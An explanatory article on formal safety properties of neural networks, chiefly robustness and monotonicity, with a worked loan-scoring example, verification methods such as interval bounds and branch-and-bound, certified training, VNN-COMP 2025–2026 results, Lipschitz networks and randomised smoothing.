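# Safety properties of machine-learning systems: robustness, monotonicity, equivalence, stability, fairness, privacy and absence of backdoors

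## What it means for a learned system to have a property

A safety property of a machine-learning system is a precise statement about the system that is either true or false. An example is "No change of one brightness level per pixel makes this classifier mistake this stop sign for a different sign." A statement such as "The classifier is reliable" is too vague to be a property until someone defines "reliable". Seven properties recur in the research. Robustness means that small changes to an input do not change the answer. Monotonicity means that a score moves in the expected direction when some factor rises. Equivalence means that a compressed copy of a model behaves like the original. Stability means that a machine controlled by a model settles into its intended state. Fairness means that a model treats groups, or people who are alike in the relevant respects, the same way. Privacy means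 that the trained model does not leak its training records. Absence of backdoors means that the model contains no planted behaviour that a hidden pattern in the input can trigger.

Such statements are necessary because of how developers build these systems. A programmer writes ordinary software line by line and can usually give a reason for each line, whereas a machine-learning developer collects examples and runs a procedure that searches for a function to fit them.

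### What training leaves open

A trained neural network is a fixed mathematical function. Its input is a list of numbers, such as pixel values or the entries of a form, which pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by stored weights, adds constants and usually applies a simple function to each result, commonly ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The weights no longer change after training, so the same input always gives the same output. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, model a trained network as a pure function f, a program that computes an output and does nothing else. A chatbot can still answer the same question in different ways because its network computes probabilities for the next word, and a separate step draws a word at random.

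Training is the search for the weights, w. The developer has m examples, each an input x with its correct output y, and a loss function ℓ that measures how far an answer lies from the correct one. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, a survey from 2018, describe the aim as minimising the average loss over the examples,

L(w) = (1/m) · Σ ℓ(f_w(x), y),

plus a term that favours simpler networks.

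A low average loss does not rule out a mistake on any particular example. If the loss is the fraction of examples a network gets wrong, one mistake in 10,000 gives a loss of 0.0001, whether it concerns a blurred cat or a pedestrian at a crossing. Even a loss of zero guarantees correct answers only on the m training inputs, because the sum has no term for any other input. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because robustness concerns inputs that lie near the examples but are not in the data.

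Developers check a trained network on fresh examples, but that check also gives only an average. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) shows how much networks with nearly the same average can differ. It compares 50 image classifiers of one design, trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They differed only in the random seed, the number behind the random choices in training. The classifiers got 75.9% of the test images right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points, but on average two of them disagreed on 16% of those images. On ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, they disagreed on 51%. Their accuracy there was only 26%, so many of these disagreements were probably between two wrong answers. Accuracy also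 varied more on heavily pixelated images, where its standard deviation was 2.4 points, roughly twenty times the figure for clean ones.

Newer experiments show the same effect and trace it to particular sources of randomness. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on each of five datasets. They varied the starting weights, the order of the examples and dropout (the random switching-off of neurons during training), first separately and then together. From each pool they kept the networks whose accuracy was within a small margin of the best, a group known as a Rashomon set. They then computed the set's ambiguity, the share of held-out inputs on which at least two members disagree. An input counts even if only one network differs from the rest. Varying the starting weights often produced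 smaller Rashomon sets with more disagreement than varying the data order or dropout did. The number of similarly accurate models is therefore a poor guide to how differently they behave, and a person's result can depend on a random number that the accuracy figure does not reflect.

### The specification paradox

Checking a neural network against the right answer for every input would defeat the purpose of having the network. *A Tale of Two Oracles*, a lecture by Manino from December 2023, explains that exhaustive testing requires an oracle, the testers' word for a source of the correct answer to any possible input. Anyone who had an oracle could use it instead of the network. Requirements raise the same problem, because a full set of them would already do the network's job. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of a classifier of animals. Specifying it completely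 would require a mathematical definition of which pictures show a dog and which a cat, and a person who could write that definition would probably not need the classifier.

A complete specification is not always a practical way to get answers, although the argument assumes it is. As Manino notes, a large trained network is an oracle for its own compressed copy, but people still want the copy because running the original takes a lot of computation. Nobody has a complete specification of any kind for recognising pedestrians or judging the tone of a sentence.

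People can state part of what they want. According to Manino, the popular partial requirements only specify what a system must not do. For example, the predicted class must not change when a few pixels do, and the training records must not leak out. Equivalence fits this description least well, since the original network determines the required answer for every input. Negative requirements are easy to satisfy in isolation. Singh and colleagues remark that a classifier that gives every input the same class is perfectly robust but has very low accuracy. The properties can therefore only supplement accuracy. They can also conflict with it, and a developer may have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

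### Three groups of requirements

Manino sorts the popular requirements into three groups:

- deterministic: robustness, monotonicity, equivalence and stability;
- probabilistic: robustness again, and fairness;
- system-level: privacy and the absence of backdoors.

A deterministic requirement is false if it has a single exception, while a probabilistic one concerns frequencies or averages. Robustness can be formulated either way. The deterministic version requires that no small change to an input alters the answer. Seshia and colleagues describe a probabilistic version that takes the worst loss a small change can cause at each input and averages it over the inputs the network is likely to receive.

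Fairness could also appear twice. Equal approval rates for two groups of applicants are a fact about proportions in a population, whereas Bollig writes fairness as a deterministic rule under which two applicants who differ only in sensitive features, such as gender, must get the same decision. The division sorts formulas, so one everyday idea can appear in more than one part of it.

Here, "system-level" covers how a model was made and who had access to it. A training procedure that protects individual records and one that does not can produce identical weights, so you cannot tell from the weights alone whether the training was private. To insert a backdoor, someone must be able to alter the training data or the weights. Seshia and colleagues instead use "system-level" for the behaviour of a whole machine with a network inside it, such as a car that must keep its distance from obstacles. Wing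 (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, follows their usage.

Cordeiro and colleagues divide the field differently, into geometric properties, which depend only on distances between data points; hyper-properties, which must hold for every possible input; and domain-specific properties, which depend on what the inputs mean. Terms also vary in meaning. Singh and colleagues use "stability" to mean that a small change in a network's input causes only a small change in its output, which is close to robustness and does not involve a machine settling.

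### A loan network and the basic terms

A very small network is enough to show how the definitions work. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on their income x1 and their debt x2, each on a scale from 0 to 4, with the function

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) − 0.5 · ReLU(x1 − 3).

The bank approves an application if g is at least 1. The first term raises g when income exceeds debt, and the second lowers g when income exceeds 3. An applicant with income 3 and debt 1 gets g = ReLU(2) − 0.5 · ReLU(0) = 2, so the bank approves the application.

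Most properties of such a network have two parts. The precondition P is the set of inputs that the property covers, and the postcondition Q is what must be true of the outputs for those inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues write the property as "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))". For the loan network, P might be "debt is at least 3" and Q might be "g is below 1", so the property means that the bank approves nobody who owes 3 or more. A property written in a form that a tool can check is called a specification.

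This property is true. If x2 is at least 3, then x1 − x2 is at most x1 − 3, so g is at most ReLU(x1 − 3) − 0.5 · ReLU(x1 − 3), which is half of ReLU(x1 − 3). Income is at most 4, so g never exceeds 0.5.

A counterexample is a concrete input that meets the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition. The property "The bank approves everyone with an income of at least 3" has many counterexamples, such as an applicant with income 3 and debt 3, whose score is 0.

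Both statements concern one applicant at a time. A relational property compares two or more runs of a network, or runs of two networks. Seshia and colleagues also use a loan example: if applicant A earns more than applicant B and all else is equal, one might expect A to be approved whenever B is. No single decision can violate this rule, so a counterexample has to be a pair of applicants. They call such statements "hyperproperties", using the word more broadly than Cordeiro does. A change in scope can turn an ordinary property into a relational one. A tester who knows the correct class of a given photograph can check robustness around it by looking at each altered version separately, but checking robustness around every possible photograph requires comparing pairs.

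### Proof, estimate and test

Suppose the bank now promises approval to everyone with an income of at least 3 and a debt of at most 2.1. The easiest check is to test the network by running it on some applicants who meet this precondition and looking at their scores. Testing can refute the promise by finding a counterexample, but it can confirm the promise only if there are few enough possible inputs to try them all. This promise is false, since an applicant with income 3 and debt 2.1 scores 0.9. The failures fill a thin triangle, with incomes between 3 and 3.2 and debts between 2 and 2.1, that makes up about 0.5% of the inputs that meet the precondition. If the bank tests 100 applicants drawn uniformly at random from those inputs, it has a 62% chance of finding no failures.

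A statistical estimate provides more information from the same runs. After 100 independent random draws without a failure, a statistician can state with 95% confidence that failures make up less than about 3% of the range. That conclusion would be correct here, even though the bank's promise is false. The estimate would also hold only for applicants who resemble the draws. If most real applicants earned slightly more than 3 and owed slightly more than 2, the bank would break its promise far more often than once in 200 cases. For this reason, Wing argues that anyone who verifies a learned model should explicitly state the assumptions about its data as part of the problem. She also warns that the reasoning could be circular, because the assumptions about unseen data may be the same ones used to build the model.

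Estimates require only the network's outputs, so an outsider can obtain them for a model whose weights are secret. When the property is about a frequency, such as approval rates across groups, an estimate is direct evidence about it.

A proof covers every input that satisfies the precondition, just as the argument about debts of 3 or more covered infinitely many applicants. Programs called verifiers search for such proofs. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time. According to Singh and colleagues, the leading verifiers for neural networks are generally incomplete, so they can return "unknown" for a property that holds.

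The loan network shows how this happens when a verifier uses a simple method that bounds each part of the formula separately. With incomes from 0 to 4 and debts from 3 to 4, ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x1 − 3) both lie between 0 and 1. Combining the highest value of the first term with the lowest value of the second gives an upper bound of 1 for g. The proof needs a bound below 1, so the verifier returns "unknown", although the true maximum is 0.5. The bound is too loose because it assumes an income of 4 in the first term and an income of 3 or less in the second, and no applicant has both. If the verifier splits the income range at 3.5 and bounds g on each part, it gets upper bounds of 0.5 and 0.75, and the proof succeeds. Larger networks can require very many such splits.

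Even a sound proof applies only to what the verifier examined. Cordeiro and colleagues warn that verification may treat a network as a function on real numbers while the running program computes with rounded ones, and that researchers have found discrepancies between the two. If a loan applicant's exact score is 1, the cutoff for approval, a rounding error in the last digit can turn an approval into a refusal.

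## Robustness: an image classifier under small pixel changes

A change too faint for a person to see can make an image classifier assign a photograph to a different class. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on provably robust networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) credit two groups with discovering the effect independently. Biggio and colleagues treated it as a security problem, and Szegedy and colleagues found it in deep image classifiers. An attacker can find such changes with little computation, but random noise of similar size rarely changes the class. A classifier can therefore pass many tests on noisy photographs and still fail against an attacker.

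### Local robustness

Local robustness means that no adversarial example exists near one particular image. Let x be the image, written as a list of numbers, and f(x) the class that the classifier gives it. The classifier is robust at x with radius r if

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r: f(x′) = f(x).

The precondition is that an image lies within distance r of x, and the postcondition is that the classifier gives it the same class as x. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, use a stricter version, which requires the correct class for all these images. A classifier can satisfy the looser version and still be wrong, for example by classifying a stop sign and every image within distance r of it as a speed-limit sign.

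The double bars stand for a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a change. Three norms are common:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single number;
- ℓ2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes;
- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes.

In the loan network, the size of the change that an approval can withstand depends on the norm. An applicant with income 3 and debt 1 scores 2, and the bank approves scores of at least 1. If income and debt may each move by up to r (the ℓ∞ norm), the worst case is that income falls by r and debt rises by r. That lowers the score by 2r, so the approval is safe up to r = 0.5. In the ℓ2 norm it is safe up to about 0.71, and in the ℓ1 norm up to 1.

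For images, researchers often use ℓ∞ and give the radius as a fraction of the brightness scale. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, so r = 8/255 allows every value to change by up to eight levels in either direction. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels and therefore 3,072 values. Even at r = 1/255, such an image has up to 3^3072 altered versions, a number with 1,466 digits, so nobody can test them all.

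### Interval bounds and branch-and-bound

A verifier can cover all the altered inputs at once by bounding each part of the formula separately, as in the earlier proof about debts of 3 or more. This method is called interval bound propagation. Take the applicant with income 3 and debt 1 again, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25. Income lies between 2.75 and 3.25 and debt between 0.75 and 1.25. The difference x1 − x2 then lies between 1.5 and 2.5, and ReLU leaves that range unchanged because it is positive. The other difference, x1 − 3, lies between −0.25 and 0.25, so ReLU(x1 − 3) lies between 0 and 0.25. The score is therefore at least

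1.5 − 0.5 · 0.25 = 1.375.

This is above the cutoff of 1, so the verifier has proved that the approval is robust.

With r = 0.45, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only 1.1 − 0.5 · 0.45 = 0.875, so the verifier must return "unknown". The true minimum is 1.1, at income 2.55 and debt 1.45. The bound is again too loose, this time because it combines a low income in the first term with a high income in the second. On its own, this calculation can prove robustness at this point only up to r = 0.4.

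Splitting the income range at 3 restores the proof, because the lower bound on the score then exceeds 1 in both halves. For incomes from 2.55 to 3, the second ReLU outputs 0, so the score is at least 1.1. For incomes from 3 to 3.45, the first term is at least 1.55 and the verifier subtracts at most 0.225, so the score is at least 1.325.

Branch-and-bound repeats this step. The verifier computes a bound, splits the problem in two if the bound is too weak, and continues until it has proved every part, found a counterexample or run out of time. For small networks, verifiers often split the range of an input. Here, an income of 3 is a good place to split because ReLU(x1 − 3) switches on there. For large networks, they usually pick a ReLU and treat its on and off cases separately. Each split can double the number of cases, and exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so verifiers still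 cannot solve some problems.

Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. Linear bound propagation keeps track of the fact that the two terms share an income, by replacing each ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below it. With r = 0.45, the line 0.5 · (x1 − 3) + 0.225 is never below ReLU(x1 − 3) for the incomes in question. Substituting it for the ReLU gives

g ≥ 0.75 · x1 − x2 + 0.6375,

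and the right-hand side has its minimum, 1.1, at income 2.55 and debt 1.45. In this case the linear bound finds the exact answer without any split.

Most verifiers also search for counterexamples. A common method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the loss and moves it back whenever it leaves the permitted set.

### The verification competition

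The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules. Each task, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and related instances form a benchmark. All tools run on rented computers of equal cost. A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing. If one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample to see which is right. The best tool on each benchmark gets a score of 100, and the others get scores in proportion to their points.

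In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half the participants had voted for, and 9 extended ones. The largest network, the image classifier VGG16, had 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. It solved 2,575 regular instances, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which uses a search strategy from solvers for logical formulas, came second with 2,437.

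Rounding also made some counterexamples in the contest unreliable, because the same input could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. The organisers therefore scored the results twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one in a million. The tolerance admitted more counterexamples, which overturned more claimed proofs. SobolBox, a tool that can report a property as proved based on a sample of the network's outputs, went from 55 wrong answers to 437.

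The organisers presented the next results in Lisbon on July 24, 2026. By then the competition had grown to 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give these results for the six highest-scoring tools on the regular benchmarks, alongside which the table shows the 2025 scores under exact checking:

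| Tool | Score 2025 (maximum 1,600) | Score 2026 (maximum 2,400) | Solved in 2026 (of 3,373) | Wrong answers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |

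Vibecheck was a newcomer, built in two months by a team at Stony Brook University using Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It finished close behind a verifier based on years of published research. The two years' scores are not directly comparable because the benchmarks changed.

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the regular instances, but the share varied widely between benchmarks. It proved all 18 properties of VGG16, which range from changes to one pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it settled 80% of the instances, and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, 88.5%. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that computes linear bounds but never splits, proved nothing on either of these two benchmarks. Their designers had removed the images that simple linear bounds could handle, so the remaining proofs depended on stronger methods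 such as branch-and-bound.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. Two small vision transformers, image classifiers built like language models, have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, yet α,β-CROWN solved only 61.5% of their instances. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. That result is uncertain, because the benchmark's designers had filtered out instances with known counterexamples, and a false proof could easily go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Difficulty depends more on how many ReLUs could be either on or off within the permitted set of inputs. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites networks so that they compute the same function with more of these undecided ReLUs, which makes the same property harder to prove.

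One benchmark has three traffic-sign classifiers, most of whose weights are restricted to +1 and −1 to save memory. Each classifier is tested on three photographs at five radii, from 1 to 15 brightness levels, which gives 45 instances. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them, and no tool proved robustness for any of the 45.

### Certified accuracy

The competition mainly evaluates verifiers. The usual measure for a network is its certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved robust. This is a lower bound on the true share, since a verifier can run out of time on a robust image.

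Networks with high certified accuracy need special training. Adversarial training searches for a damaging change to each training image and teaches the network to classify the altered image correctly. The network then resists known attacks, but nobody has a guarantee against stronger ones. Certified training uses interval bounds to calculate an upper limit on the loss that any permitted change could cause, and minimises that limit. Several recent methods combine the two. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

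α · L_ver + (1 − α) · L_adv,

where L_ver is the upper limit from the interval bounds and L_adv is the loss on the image that the attack found. Its weight α is a main control over the balance between certified and ordinary accuracy.

Ladner and colleagues report the following figures for six networks trained with MTL-IBP, which the benchmark's proposer describes as state of the art. The verifier was α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. All radii are in the ℓ∞ norm.

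| Images and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

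Networks with these guarantees are much less accurate. Ordinary networks classify well over 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 57% for a network that has to withstand changes of eight brightness levels.

Certified accuracy depends on both the quality of the network and the power of the verifier. In the table, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one at radius 2/255 (60.3% against 66.0%), but it may be the better network and harder to verify. If every image on which the verifier timed out were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%.

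Progress at the larger radius, 8/255, has almost stopped. Kaulen and colleagues retuned older and newer training methods with the same search procedure and compared them across the whole range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, plain interval-bound training was still among the best choices for anyone who prefers higher ordinary accuracy. The newer methods had a clearer advantage at 2/255.

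Published figures are probably too high because researchers commonly choose their training settings using results on the test images, which are supposed to stand in for unseen data. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos chose the settings on separate images instead, the trade-offs on CIFAR-10 were worse for every method. They also found that lowering the verification time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cut the total time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208 without changing the set of best trade-offs.

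### Global robustness and Lipschitz bounds

Certificates for 10,000 test images do not cover the photograph that a car's camera takes tomorrow. Global robustness is meant to cover every input at once. The obvious definition is

for all x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r: f(x) = f(x′).

No useful classifier satisfies this. Suppose a classifier correctly recognises a photograph of a stop sign and another of a speed-limit sign. Anyone can turn the first photograph into the second in at most 255 steps, changing each value by at most one brightness level per step. Because the classifier assigns the two photographs different classes, its output must change at some step, and the images before and after that step form a counterexample with r = 1/255. In the loan network, an applicant with income 2.5 and debt 1.5 scores exactly 1 and is approved, but the same applicant with a debt of 1.501 is refused.

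Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, fix the definition by exempting inputs near the boundary. They require f(x) = f(x′) only if the network's confidence at x, the probability it assigns to its top class, is above a threshold κ. The step at which the stop sign becomes a speed-limit sign then does not violate the definition, provided the network's confidence is no higher than κ on both sides of it. To check the property, they combine two copies of the network into a single product network, so that a tool for single networks can compare the two outputs.

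A network whose confidence never exceeds κ satisfies the repaired property trivially, so a proof needs to come with the share of realistic inputs on which confidence exceeds κ. The network can also be highly confident in a wrong answer.

A Lipschitz bound can provide a similar guarantee by direct calculation. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. In the ℓ∞ norm, the loan score has L = 2, because changing income and debt by up to r each moves the score by at most 2r. Every applicant whose score is more than 2r from the cutoff therefore keeps the same decision under any such change. This is global robustness with an exemption for borderline cases, identified here by their distance from the cutoff instead of by confidence.

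The same constant gives each applicant a certified radius, the distance from the cutoff divided by 2. For income 3 and debt 1 the result is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, which is exactly right. For income 4 and debt 0 the score is 3.5 and the certified radius is 1.25, although the true radius is 1.5. The certificate is too small because it assumes that the score falls at its maximum rate everywhere, and above an income of 3 it falls more slowly. For a classifier with several classes, Brau and colleagues give the certified ℓ2 radius as

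(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

One run of the network is enough to compute it, so a machine could check every new photograph as it arrives.

Finding a small enough L is difficult. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid bound, but it is usually too large for the certified radii to be useful. Even in the loan network, adding separate bounds on the two terms gives L = 2.5 instead of 2, which reduces the certified radius at income 3 and debt 1 to 0.4. Designers therefore build networks from layers whose constant is at most 1.

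*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) does this with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length. It also replaces convolutions, the operations that normally combine neighbouring pixels, with simple shifts of part of the data. A theorem in the paper supports this choice by showing that a convolution on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. Most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters and soon stopped improving as they grew. LipNeXt reaches one to two billion parameters on ImageNet and improves certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks.

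Such a radius is smaller than it sounds. An ImageNet photograph at the usual input size has 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 change of 1 spread equally over them moves each by less than one brightness level. For comparison, moving every value of a CIFAR-10 image by eight levels is an ℓ2 change of about 1.74.

### Probabilistic robustness and randomised smoothing

Local robustness fails if there is a single adversarial example, even one that random noise would almost never produce. For a camera with a noisy sensor and no attacker, it may be enough to meet a weaker requirement that the class stays the same with probability at least 99.9% under noise from a stated distribution. A tester can estimate this probability by running the classifier on noisy copies of the image. Manino places this version of robustness among the probabilistic requirements.

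Randomised smoothing uses random noise to obtain a guarantee against the worst change. It turns any classifier into a new, smoothed one, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent class. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most frequent class and p_B the probability for the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2019 that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within the ℓ2 radius

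R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, the simpler expression σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) is always a safe radius when p_A is above one half. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, it gives 0.64.

The formula works because a small change to the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, the cloud moves straight towards the region where the original classifier gives other answers, and a shift of length s lowers p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ). The class keeps its majority as long as this value is above one half, which means s must be below σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

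In practice the user has to estimate p_A from votes. If σ = 0.5 and all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same class, then with 99.9% confidence p_A is at least 0.993, and the certified radius is 1.23. A unanimous vote of 100,000 copies raises the radius only to 1.91. The guarantee covers every change within the radius, but the evidence for it is statistical and has a small chance of being wrong. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the original may still have adversarial examples very close to the image.

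Randomised smoothing works with networks of any size because it treats the original classifier as a black box. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 by using a separate network to remove the noise before classification. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still lists randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading certified methods for ℓ2 changes.

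Running the network many times per image still makes certification slow. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds it up almost tenfold by passing the noise through a linear approximation of the network. On CIFAR-10 it reports a certified accuracy of 76.1% at an ℓ1 radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. These certificates depend on how closely the approximation matches the network, so it would be premature to rank them alongside certificates based on votes alone.

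### Small norms and visual similarity

All these results depend on a norm, which is a crude measure of whether two pictures look the same. Making a photograph ten levels brighter throughout puts it outside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, although few people would notice the change. Moving a sharp edge between black and white by one pixel changes some values by the full 255 levels. A large ball can also contain pictures with different meanings, such as speed limit signs for 30 and 80, which differ by only a few strokes.

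The objection is weaker against counterexamples than against proofs. At a radius of one or two brightness levels, nobody can see the change, so a counterexample there is a real fault in the classifier. A norm ball is also practical, because a developer can specify it without defining what the picture shows. However, a proof for the ball does not apply to a sign that is tilted, in shadow or covered in snow.

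Researchers have responded by describing such changes directly. Let T(x, t) be the image x rotated by t degrees. A developer can then require f(T(x, t)) = f(x) for every t from −5 to 5. This precondition has one free variable, whereas a norm ball around a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The verifier still needs a description of T that it can analyse, and producing one is often the main difficulty.

MetaRoom, one of the competition's benchmarks, uses images of indoor objects seen by a moving camera. Its designers calculate the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during a movement and give the verifier the box of all images within those ranges. In 2026 the best tools settled 99 of the 100 instances, 93 of them with proofs. The movements are tiny, on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. The box also contains a vast number of images that no camera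 position would produce, so larger movements would probably make it too big for a proof.

Unlike rotation, the effect of weather on an image does not follow a simple formula. One option is to train a second network that generates altered images and connect it to the classifier. The combined network takes as input a few numbers that control the alteration, and the verifier covers a range of them. A competition benchmark applies this method to handwritten digits with a slanting distortion called shear. Six tools settled all 72 instances, 64 with proofs and 8 with counterexamples. In another benchmark, a generator produces road scenes with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and another network estimates that distance. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and the best tools settled 20 of 21 instances.

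A generator trained on photographs of fog or rain could extend the method to weather. The proof would cover only the fog and rain the generator can produce, and someone would still have to show that real fog and rain look like the generated images.

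## Monotonicity: scores that must not fall when a favourable factor rises

A model is monotone in an input if raising that input, while all others stay the same, never lowers the output. The definition applies to a stated region X of inputs. A function f is monotone in input i over X if

for all x, x′ in X with x_i ≤ x′_i and x_k = x′_k for every k ≠ i: f(x) ≤ f(x′).

The score may stay the same when the input rises. For an input that should lower the score, such as debt, the last inequality is reversed. Monotonicity in several inputs means that the score does not fall when any or all of them rise. Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, point out that checking these inputs one at a time is enough if X is a box, meaning that each input has its own fixed range.

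The loan network is not monotone in income. At debt 4, an applicant with income 3 scores 0, while an applicant with income 4 scores ReLU(0) − 0.5 · ReLU(1) = −0.5. The score falls as income rises wherever income is above 3 and debt exceeds income, a triangle that makes up about 3% of the input region. The bank refuses everyone in that triangle, so the fault affects no loan decisions. It matters only if the bank also uses the score for something else, such as choosing which refused applicants get a second look.

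Accuracy figures would not reveal this fault because they count decisions. The robustness check at income 3 and debt 1 would not reveal it either, because even at the largest safe radius, 0.5, it covers only applicants whose income exceeds their debt.

### Who asks for monotonicity

Fairness is a common reason to require monotonicity. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) give the example of a university that admits one student over another who has a higher test score and is otherwise identical. In other cases, the requirement follows from what the output means. The probability that an event, such as a patient's death, has happened by a given time cannot fall as time passes, so *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses a monotone network to model it.

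Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, writes that regulation imposes monotonicity in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support, but cites no rule. Actual rules can be much narrower. In the United States, Regulation B allows a credit-scoring system to use age only if it does not count an elderly applicant's age against them. It does not require scores to be monotone in general.

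### The product network

Like global robustness, monotonicity compares two runs, so a verifier can check it on a product network made of two copies. For income, the product network takes a lower income a, a higher income b and one debt x2 that feeds both copies. Its output is

p(a, b, x2) = g(b, x2) − g(a, x2),

and the postcondition is p ≥ 0. The two applicants with debt 4 give p(3, 4, 4) = −0.5, which is a violation.

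Most verifiers require a fixed range for each input, but the condition a ≤ b links two inputs. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, put a small fixed network in front of the two copies. This network takes any two values and passes the smaller to one copy and the larger to the other. A ReLU network can do this exactly because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. An existing verifier can then check the whole construction, although Wurm shows that the problem is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks.

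Using two copies can make loose bounds worse. The loan score never rises with debt, so for two applicants with the same income, the score at the lower debt minus the score at the higher debt is never negative. A verifier that bounds each copy separately computes a range of −0.5 to 4 for both scores. It can then prove only that the difference is at least −4.5, because the separate bounds don't reflect that the applicants have the same income. Bounding the slope of the score avoids this problem. The slope with respect to debt is −1 where income exceeds debt and 0 elsewhere, so the score cannot rise as debt increases.

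### Networks that are monotone by construction

Some network designs are monotone whatever weights training produces. The simplest uses ReLU and allows only non-negative weights. ReLU never falls when its input rises, so the network's output cannot fall when one of its inputs rises. A developer can negate an input that should never raise the score, such as debt, and can let first-layer weights take either sign for inputs that need no particular direction.

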